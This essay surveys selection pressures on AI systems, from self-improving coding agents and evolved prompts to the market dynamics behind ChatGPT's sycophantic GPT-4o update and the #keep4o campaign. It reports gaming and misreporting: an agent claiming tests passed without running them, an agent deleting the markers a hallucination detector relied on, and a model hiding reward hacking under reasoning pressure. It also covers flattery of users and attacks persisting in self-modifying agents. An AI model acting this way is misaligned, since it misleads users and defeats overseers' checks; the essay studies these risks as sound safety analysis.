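In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system evolves coding agents, each made of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and working methods. Each agent rewrites this code, while the language model stays the same.

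The experiment started with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent as the parent. The parent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code to create a new agent. The new agent then tried 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real open-source software. If it could still edit code, it got 50 more, and only the strongest agents went on to a total of 200 tasks.

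The archive kept every agent that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored badly, so selection worked mainly through the choice of parents. An agent's chance of being a parent rose with its score and fell with the number of children it already had. For example, suppose each agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has three children gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 30% and has one child gets 15. The second agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent, despite its lower score.

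The share of SWE-bench tasks that the best agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The final agent could edit part of a file instead of rewriting all of it. It also made several attempts at a problem and used a second model to choose among them. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, did worse than their parents. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they removed the archive and always built on the latest working version. Results were also worse when the original agent wrote all the changes, so the agents had become better at improving agents.

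The evolved code was a true module because it still helped after the researchers changed the language model. They had evolved it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original code.

A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller. This gap can arise without any agent cheating. Luck can easily shift a score on 50 tasks by six or seven percentage points, so a search that selects high scorers will select lucky agents as well as good ones. The agents may also have become better at those 50 tasks in particular.

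Later systems have changed how the search chooses parents and modifies agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, the agent and all its descendants. This resembles Harris's lineage exponent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes another successor, Hyperagents (2026), which lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

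However, "evolving" does not always imply selection. Live-SWE-Agent, for example, improves its own tools while it works. If a single agent changes itself and has no rivals, the change belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

### Prompts and merged models

Evolving prompts takes little compute because changing one requires no training. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved populations of prompts for tasks such as school mathematics problems. The program repeatedly took two prompts and measured how many of 100 practice questions a language model answered correctly with each. The model then wrote an altered copy of the better prompt, and this copy replaced the worse one. The instructions for altering prompts evolved too, so a lineage could inherit a better way of producing variants. On the mathematics problems, the evolved prompts reached 83.9% accuracy,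 compared with 80.2% for an earlier automatic method.

Other researchers have evolved recipes for merging models. A recipe specifies how much each original model contributes to the parameters of the new one. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, started with one model good at Japanese and two good at mathematics in English. Their search generated recipes, built a model from each, tested the models on mathematics problems in Japanese, and generated more recipes similar to the best ones. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%.

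| What evolves | Who or what writes the variants | What determines the score | Who set the score | Example of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs (AlphaEvolve) | Gemini models | An evaluator for each problem | The user | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| An agent's code (Darwin Gödel Machine) | The agent itself | Coding tasks solved | The researchers | From 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench |
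| Prompts (Promptbreeder) | A language model | Correct answers to practice questions | The researchers | 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for an earlier method |
| Merging recipes | A search program | Correct answers in Japanese | The researchers | 52.0%, compared with 30.0% for the best original model |

### Did any system reward an agent for surviving?

None of these systems rewarded a whole agent for staying in existence. AlphaEvolve's programs spread by doing jobs such as scheduling well. A prompt in Promptbreeder has to win contests to avoid replacement, but it wins by helping the model answer questions. Merged models can be discarded, as Drexler's argument suggests, because the search needs only their recipes and scores.

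The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to breeding whole agents, since each new agent inherits all of its parent's code. But working agents stay in the archive whatever they do, so an agent would gain nothing by resisting deletion. It would also gain little by multiplying, because each child reduces its chance of having another. The system requires agents to remain able to edit code, and those that lose this ability leave no descendants. Organisms in nature also need certain abilities to reproduce, but these agents can reproduce only when the system selects them.

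Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a technique "edging closer" to an ecosystem. That description fits how the agents vary, since they write their own successors, but it fits selection less well because the agents cannot change the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine goes a little further by rewarding agents for the success of their descendants, though success still means doing well on tasks that people chose.

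The evidence is limited because the main experiment produced only 80 new agents in about two weeks, all in isolated computing environments with strict time limits. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour in them, but a search that ran for thousands of rounds on tasks lasting months might favour different habits, such as avoiding interruptions.

### Passing the test without doing the task

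Engineers have long known that evolution exploits mistakes in a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from many laboratories. In one example, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly. Some grew very tall and fell over, which gave them a high speed without walking.

Another search was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program. Its test checked whether any items were out of order, so the search produced a program that always returned an empty list. In a third case, the task was to stop a landing aircraft with as little force as possible. Some variants applied a force that would have killed the pilot, but they got perfect scores because the number was too large for the simulator to store and was recorded as zero.

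The most relevant case for AI safety involved small programs that copied themselves. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This seemed to work at first, but the copying rate began to rise again because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them.

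Ofria then gave the test the same kinds of inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved to randomly carry out or skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck and copied themselves quickly afterwards.

Ofria's result weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. His programs could not want or plan anything. A mutant that copied itself quickly everywhere failed the test and died, while one that did so only outside the test survived and multiplied. So selection can produce concealment if a test removes a trait that is an advantage everywhere else. This may happen less easily with AI models, because developers can inspect them in many ways and will usually change a test that stops working. But Ofria changed his test too, and the programs evolved a way around the new one.

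The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case with modern AI. When its language model had a long history of work to read, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. Once, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would prevent this.

The engineers put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent earned one point if it showed no sign of this, and up to one more for using tools whenever it called the model, for a maximum score of 2.0.

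Over 150 rounds, agents in one line got better at detecting invented results and began removing them from the text. The best of them scored 1.67. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line. It had stopped putting the markers in the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find, although the model could still invent results.

This agent was the best parent in the archive by the search's criterion. The researchers found the problem by looking at what it had changed. They had already hidden the detector's code from the agents, because agents that could read the code gamed the score more often. But the markers were part of the code that the agents could edit, so hiding the detector did not protect it. A safer design would have had a separate program record tool use where the agents could not change the record.

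The result agrees with Harris's theorem on deception, but here the evaluator was code, so automatic scoring did not solve the problem.

### Hiding shortcuts during training

Something similar can happen without an evolutionary search. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for shortcuts known as reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google did not use the run for any production model.

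The model discussed shortcuts less openly, and words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by 26%, in line with those features. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

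Google also looked at a comparable run in which the evaluator couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first. One small run isn't enough to tell how large the effect would be in other models.

This was ordinary training, not evolution, because no variants competed to leave successors. The result is still relevant to selection because both processes act on what the evaluator can see. If developers trained 20 models and kept the one whose reasoning mentioned the fewest shortcuts, they might choose an honest model or one that took shortcuts but rarely mentioned them. They would need to check the solutions some other way to tell which they had chosen.

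Researchers have begun to measure such pressures more systematically. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes which pressures make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A method like this could help developers find out why a trait is spreading before they try to penalise it.

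### Do self-evolving agents become less safe?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, surveyed the risks of agents that change themselves. They call an agent self-evolving if feedback guides its changes, the changes last beyond one session, and the agent decides when and what to change without human approval at each step. This definition doesn't require a population, so an agent that rewrites its own memory qualifies even if it has no competitors and leaves no copies. Most of the survey is therefore about inheritance and change rather than selection.

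The survey's own measurements come from two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw adds self-modification to a more conventional agent, while Hermes is designed around it. The researchers tried 40 attacks, including attempts to steal information and disrupt the agent's work. In Hermes, all 40 persisted through the agent's self-modification, and the built-in security scanner blocked only one. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a blocked attack should not persist, but either way the scanner gave almost no protection.

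These results show that harmful changes can last once somebody has planted them. In Lewontin's terms, the experiment tested inheritance but not differences in fitness, because the researchers did not measure whether compromised agents left more successors than safe ones. The results therefore do not show that a population will drift towards unsafe agents.

Lin and colleagues credit Shao and colleagues with the first empirical evidence that agents can develop unsafe behaviour as they accumulate experience, even without an attacker. They also cite studies that found that malicious instructions can reinforce themselves over repeated updates, and that small departures from intended behaviour can grow into serious ones. These results are closer to drift, but an agent that becomes less safe as it learns has changed within its own lifetime. Selection would add to the problem only if people or programs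 then copied the less safe agents more often than the safer ones.

The survey's broader claims are the researchers' own analysis. They divide a self-evolving system into five parts and its life into five stages, and judge that 17 of the 25 combinations face critical threats with no effective defence. They also describe seven ways in which self-evolution could make threats worse. For example, selection could favour harmful variants that score well, agents could evolve to deceive their evaluators, and a dangerous but useful tool could stay in an agent's library and pass to every later generation. These mechanisms are plausible, but the ratings do not measure how often they occur.

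The survey warns that if an agent can modify a safety check, the search may change the check along with everything else. This happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine when one of its agents removed the markers. The survey also claims that developers cannot precisely undo changes to a model's parameters, which seems wrong when they have saved a copy of the earlier parameters. They can restore that copy exactly, although they may not know which version was the last safe one.

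The main risk the survey describes for populations is contagion. Agents that share memories or tools can pass on harmful instructions as well as useful ones. If one agent in a group of 100 had a harmful instruction in its memory, and each affected agent passed it to two unaffected agents every round, 81 agents would be affected after four rounds. The instruction can spread without any agent leaving more copies of itself than another, so a test of the agents' relative fitness would miss it. This is horizontal transfer, and developers could slow it by checking what agents share before other agents can read it.

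To find out whether selection makes agents less safe, researchers would have to start with a mix of safer and less safe agents, copy them according to a realistic score, and compare the result with a population copied at random. Pilgrim and colleagues did this for accuracy in their simulated market. The same design would work for how reliably agents obey instructions to stop or how honestly they report test results.

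## What does the market for AI products select for?

Customers, companies and governments adopt or drop each AI product as a whole, but popularity alone doesn't give a model successors. A trait that attracts customers becomes more common only if it also affects what developers build next.

### From one model to the next

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Developers first train a model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, with a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Staff run standard tests on promising candidates, experts chat with them, and a small number of users try them in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people.

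A trait that users like can reach later models by several routes:

| Route | How the trait passes on | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that users rated highly | Learned from data |
| Usage | Developers release the candidate that users come back to most | Selected from several candidates |
| Revenue | A company with a popular model can afford to build more successors | Selected among companies' products |
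| Text | One model's answers end up in the text used to train another | Learned from data |
| Imitation | A rival sees what sells and builds it into its own model | Designed, in response to the market |

Ratings can change a model without any competition between models, and a small adjustment to how the ratings are weighted can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If accuracy makes up 60% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74. If accuracy makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.72, and training will make the model more flattering.

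A/B tests do involve selection, since developers compare several versions and keep one. Which one they keep depends on what they measure. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that companies probably look mainly at whether people keep using the product, because this is easier to measure than whether an answer helped and affects earnings more directly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that people's return shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, which is often true, though people also come back to things that flatter them.

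Revenue is a cruder signal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT's net revenue from mobile apps rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI could use the money to build more models, but it couldn't tell from the increase which of GPT-4o's traits customers were paying for.

A trait can spread by imitation, without anyone copying code. Hendrycks gives the example of TikTok, whose competitors began pushing short, addictive videos on their own users.

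### Three predictions

Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that get around limits. He also expects some systems to become hard to stop using. They might persuade their owners that an easy off-switch makes them unreliable, become essential to people's wellbeing, or take on human traits that make people feel compassion for them.

Boudry and Friederich accept that a market can produce results nobody in it wanted. But they expect customers, regulators and courts to make dangerous products unprofitable, so that selfish systems would have no advantage over docile ones.

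Drexler expects the market to select for AI systems that please people, and he thinks this could be catastrophic. In *The Resource Frame*, he points out that dogs keep appealing puppy-like features into adulthood and depend on their owners. With AI, he worries that people could become dependent instead, and lose some of their skills, judgement and ability to act for themselves. He cites social media as a precedent, because programs that companies optimised to hold people's attention have caused addiction and polarisation even though the programs had no goals of their own.

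These predictions overlap, since flattery is also on Hendrycks's list of traits that could help an AI spread. They differ most clearly on traits that are both popular and harmful. Boudry and Friederich's argument requires somebody to notice the harm and act on it, whereas Drexler worries that people will keep choosing such traits because they like them.

### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

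Boudry and Friederich's main evidence comes from two older technologies. Airlines compete for customers, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers want safe flights, so airlines publicise their safety records and investigate every accident thoroughly. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Better engineering also made flying safer, as did national and international regulation.

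Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors quickly would erode safety standards. Some analysts now think the safety rules are so strict that they have held the industry back.

These examples show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous, and Hendrycks accepts this. The disagreement is about whether AI will face the same pressures that Boudry and Friederich identify in the older industries: customers' desire for safety, strict regulation and liability law.

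The two industries also faced different pressures from each other. Passengers have an obvious reason to avoid a careless airline. But households usually can't tell which power station produced their electricity, so customers can hardly have made reactors safer by shopping around. Regulators were probably responsible for most of the improvement.

AI resembles aviation when it fails in ways that customers can see and dislike. If an assistant deletes a company's files, the company may well switch to a competitor. But customers may reward a failure like flattery, because they may enjoy it, the harm may take months to appear, and some of the harm may fall on other people, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

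AI is also harder to regulate than nuclear power, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. A nuclear inspector can concentrate on known dangers, such as a loss of coolant that melts the reactor core. An AI system with thousands of uses could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power, or cause a kind of harm nobody has thought of. They reply that many uses will also lead to many tests and rules, and see no reason these would favour selfishness. This is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about Drexler's prediction, because a harmful trait can get through any number of tests if none is designed to detect it.

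### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act impulsively.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. They kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried those on some users. The best performer was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

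The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise people and keep them talking. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users than to the team's impression, and released HH.

OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had probably increased flattery when combined. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Nobody designed the flattery, and OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged it. HH learned it from data, and it reached the public because OpenAI selected HH from among the candidates.

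Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Within two days, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It also promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good.

The quick withdrawal supports Boudry and Friederich, since public criticism pushed OpenAI to drop a bad product. But the criticism worked because the flattery was blatant. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chief executive said GG was also too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a useless or mildly harmful gene spreads because it lies close to a useful one on the same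 chromosome. GG's flattery likewise reached hundreds of millions of people because it came with those improvements.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some of these people might have had a crisis anyway, so we can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused one, but they show that the possible harm goes well beyond bad business plans.

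### Do people prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that the writer of every post was in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not in the wrong 51% of the time. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

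Competing products can share a trait, such as flattering users, even if the market did not select for it. Companies train their models on similar human writing, ask people to rate answers and borrow one another's methods, so all the models could have learned to flatter even if flattery won no customers. To measure selection, researchers would also need to measure flattery in the candidate models that companies rejected.

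The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are more informative about selection because they tested whether flattery makes people like a model more. The researchers asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Half the conversations were meant to be with a version that took the user's side, and the rest with one that did not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than the others. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

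In another experiment, 804 people read a description of an imaginary conflict and one answer from an AI. Readers again rated the flattering answers about 9% higher. These answers also had a larger effect on judgement, leading readers to see the person in the story as 62% more in the right and 28% less willing to make amends.

Flattery was assigned at random in both experiments, so it very likely caused these differences. These results are good evidence for Drexler's prediction, because the trait that weakened people's judgement also made the product more attractive.

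The experiments isolate the effect of flattery, but they measure only whether people say they would use a model again, which is not yet evidence about what happens in a market. Those people may not return, and they might tire of constant praise after a month. The A/B test of HH partly fills this gap because real users did come back more often, although HH may also have attracted them for reasons other than flattery.

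### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which praised users less and challenged their delusions more. Thousands of people protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Many users also objected that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose.

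Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an adequate replacement. Only about 2% of all posts with clear content were mainly about finding an alternative.

The posts came from 6,270 accounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so these accounts amounted to fewer than one in 100,000 users. The campaign shows how strongly some people felt, but not what most users wanted.

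The protests resemble Hendrycks's prediction that some AI systems will be hard to switch off because people depend on them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considered this kind of attachment a safety concern, since a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Lai and Wu studied public posts, not conversations with GPT-4o, so they could not tell whether the model ever encouraged anyone to defend it. Such encouragement wouldn't have been necessary, because people can become attached to a friendly product or need it for work.

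Users' attachment to GPT-4o also did not stop OpenAI from retiring it at the height of the protests. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The company had restored it for paying customers, so this figure may understate its popularity among those who had the choice if it also counts people without a paid account. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API.

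GPT-4o's influence on its successors may matter more than its survival. OpenAI said that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT only a month after GPT-4o. By then, it had used the idea of a warmer, adjustable assistant in another model. OpenAI's *Model release notes* also credit user feedback for changes to the tone of the later GPT-5.3 Instant.

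In this case, developers designed the trait into the new models, but they did so because of how customers reacted. A trait can therefore spread through the market even after the model that made it popular is gone. A warm assistant can still avoid flattery and tell people they are wrong. The danger Drexler describes would arise if companies kept adjusting the tone to make people stay longer, without checking how this affected them.

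### Is there a race towards alignment?

If AI were like aviation, companies would compete to offer the best-behaved model, and each new model would tend to be safer than the last. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 provides some evidence of this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. An MIT laboratory also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. However, GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots, and companies have less commercial reason to solve that problem than any other.

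GPT-5 became safer mainly by design, after the failed April update and reports of users in distress. Customers did not reward OpenAI for all of this work. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, the chief executive said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks and ChatGPT could be more like a friend again.

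Courts may push in the other direction. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths, and Boudry and Friederich expect liability of this kind to be one of the pressures that make AI safer. But an A/B test can show within days which version people prefer, while a lawsuit can take years, so a company may release several more models before it learns what the first one will cost in court.

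Customers may not apply much pressure either. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million. An airline that harmed 0.15% of its passengers would soon lose its customers, but most chatbot users never see such cases and have little reason to leave.

One comparison between two models from the same company cannot show that the industry is racing towards alignment. Researchers would have to give the same tests to successive models from several companies and find that scores improve and that customers move to the models with the best scores. Improvement alone might come from regulation, employees' concern about safety, or training models to pass the tests. Customers may not choose models this way, since ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer product in history without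 a test for sycophancy in its release process.

### Selection among interacting agents

Agents that interact may face further pressures. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list selection pressures among seven factors that could make groups of AI agents dangerous. They compare gradient descent to the growth of a single organism, and see decisions by developers, customers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban as closer to natural selection. They also distinguish competition from selection, since agents can compete even when nothing about them can change as a result.

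Hammond and colleagues suggest that competition could favour aggression, deception and spite, especially if developers judge agents by how they do relative to others. Suppose an agent can spend $1 to make its rival lose $3. An agent that only maximises its own earnings will refuse, because it would lose $1. But if a developer copies whichever agent finishes ahead, spending the dollar improves the agent's position relative to its rival by $2. The developer could remove this reward for spite by judging each agent on its own earnings.

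Selection can have different results for agents based on different models. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) with populations of agents based on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The agents repeatedly faced a social dilemma, in which each does better by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had succeeded. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and became less cooperative, while the rate for Gemini agents was unstable and often below 60%.

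The strategies spread by selection, but the differences between the populations probably came from what the models had learned in training. This weakens any prediction based on competition alone. But the experiment does not show which model would win in a mixed market, because a cooperative agent may do well among other cooperative agents and badly among agents that exploit it. The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

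### Giving up control gradually

People might lose control of important decisions even if no AI ever wanted to make them. In *Instrumental succession*, Preston Estep argues that the companies and governments that control AI systems already do for them what a power-seeking AI would do for itself. They protect the systems from attack, shutdown and tampering, make them more capable, and obtain more money, energy and computers for them. They do this for their own reasons, but as the systems improve, people let AI make more of the decisions.

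In 1863, Samuel Butler said much the same about people who tended machines. Estep's version helps separate two parts of Hendrycks's argument. Competition could lead companies to delegate more and more to AI systems, as Hendrycks expects, without making those systems selfish. In that case, a business practice spreads. Companies save money by checking less, and others copy them.

Suppose a bank's AI decides 1,000 loan applications a month and gets 1% of them wrong. At first, employees check every decision and find ten mistakes a month. The bank then halves the number of checks each year to save money. After four years, employees check about 62 decisions a month and find about two mistakes every three months. Managers may conclude the AI has become more reliable, although its error rate hasn't changed, and competitors may decide they don't need the checks either.

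The release of HH had something in common with this. Experienced employees thought the model was behaving badly, but OpenAI relied on the results of its A/B test. Nobody gave an AI the power to decide, and HH influenced the decision only by pleasing the people who tried it.

Estep shows how a gradual transfer could happen, but not that it must continue until people control nothing important. OpenAI went against its own figures two days later, and Drexler has argued that companies have little reason to hand over their strategic decisions. Reversing a decision becomes harder when nobody remembers how to do the work without AI, or when customers object to any change, as they did with GPT-4o. The bank could at least avoid misleading itself by having employees check the same number of randomly chosen decisions every month. The number of mistakes they found would then fall only if the AI improved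 or they got lucky.

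## What would happen if AI systems copied themselves without human control?

Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller's group agree that it would be dangerous for AI systems to go feral, copying themselves with nobody deciding which ones survive. They disagree about how close this is and how much damage it would do. Nobody has observed modern AI systems evolving this way, so most of the evidence comes from much simpler programs and small simulated populations of language-model agents.

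### Digital organisms

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves. Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program by hand. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. Its descendants competed for processor time, which the system gave each program in short turns, and for memory, which had room for 60,000 instructions, or 750 programs of the original length. According to Ars Electronica, a "reaper" killed programs to keep some memory free. Random errors made the descendants differ, and Ray set no goal for them.

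Parasites arose because of the way Tierra's programs found instructions. In ordinary machine code, a jump command gives the numerical address of the next instruction to run. In Tierra, it gave a short pattern, and the system searched in both directions for the nearest match, which could be inside another program. Programs could not write in a neighbour's memory, but they could run its code, so a mutant that had lost its own copying instructions could reproduce by using a neighbour's. A parasite half as long as its host could reproduce about twice as fast because it had half as many instructions to copy. But parasites that crowded out their hosts could no longer reproduce, so the two populations limited each other, as they do in nature. Ray also saw hosts that were immune to parasites, and "hyper-parasites" that exploited the parasites.

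Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that parasites appear to be inevitable in evolving populations of replicators. In the Tierra simulation, parasites evolved from a program that could only copy itself, which supports Hendrycks's claim that selection tends to produce selfish traits. However, usefulness to people had no effect on a program's fitness in Tierra, whereas it has a large effect on which AI products developers build and keep.

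Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving on real machines could become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. He also doubted that programs in ordinary machine code would evolve much, because almost any random change breaks them. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions, which made mutations less destructive.

Avida, a later system, works in much the same way but gives programs extra processor time for doing certain calculations. Its programs copy themselves, but people set part of the fitness function. Charles Ofria's programs, which evolved to hide their copying speed from a test, ran in Avida.

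Both systems start with a self-copying program that someone wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying could begin without such a program. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair, ran it as a program and split it again. The strings could overwrite themselves and each other, but the simulation did not score them. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

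Whether self-copying programs appeared depended on the programming language. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of program runs. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because the strings modified themselves and each other. Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), using a new test that could detect a single self-copying program before it spread. On average, the soup went through about 5 million programs before the first one appeared. Random strings with a well-chosen mix of instructions produced one self-copying program in every 94,000 strings, without any interaction. But a self-copying program does not always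 take over, because it must be able to overwrite others to do so. In the 2024 experiments, even when the soup began with a working self-copying program, a takeover occurred within 128 rounds only 22% of the time.

### Do populations of language-model agents evolve?

A program in Tierra inherited all the instructions that determined its behaviour. Language-model agents in an experiment usually share one model, which determines most of their behaviour, and differ only in a short text or a few numbers. They may therefore act like evolved animals because the model was trained on text about animals and people, even if they inherited nothing from earlier agents.

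*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a simulated world where they could gather energy and reproduce. When resources were plentiful, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after they had the required 150 units of energy. The paper compares their behaviour to reproductive strategies in biology, but any population grows exponentially if its members reproduce whenever they can, whether or not it has evolved.

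*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) compared pressure to survive with competition for mates. In the main survival runs, 16 agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food on a grid and could trade with or attack one another. Each agent used up food every turn and died if it ran out. When the agents needed 2 units per turn, they completed 11 trades in one run and 12 in another. They completed 29 when they needed 5 units, but only 8 when they needed 7, because most of them soon died.

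In the run with mate choice, agents again needed only 2 units of food. Eight of them could propose reproduction, and eight others could accept or refuse. There were no attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the survival runs with the same food requirement. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates eliminates aggression.

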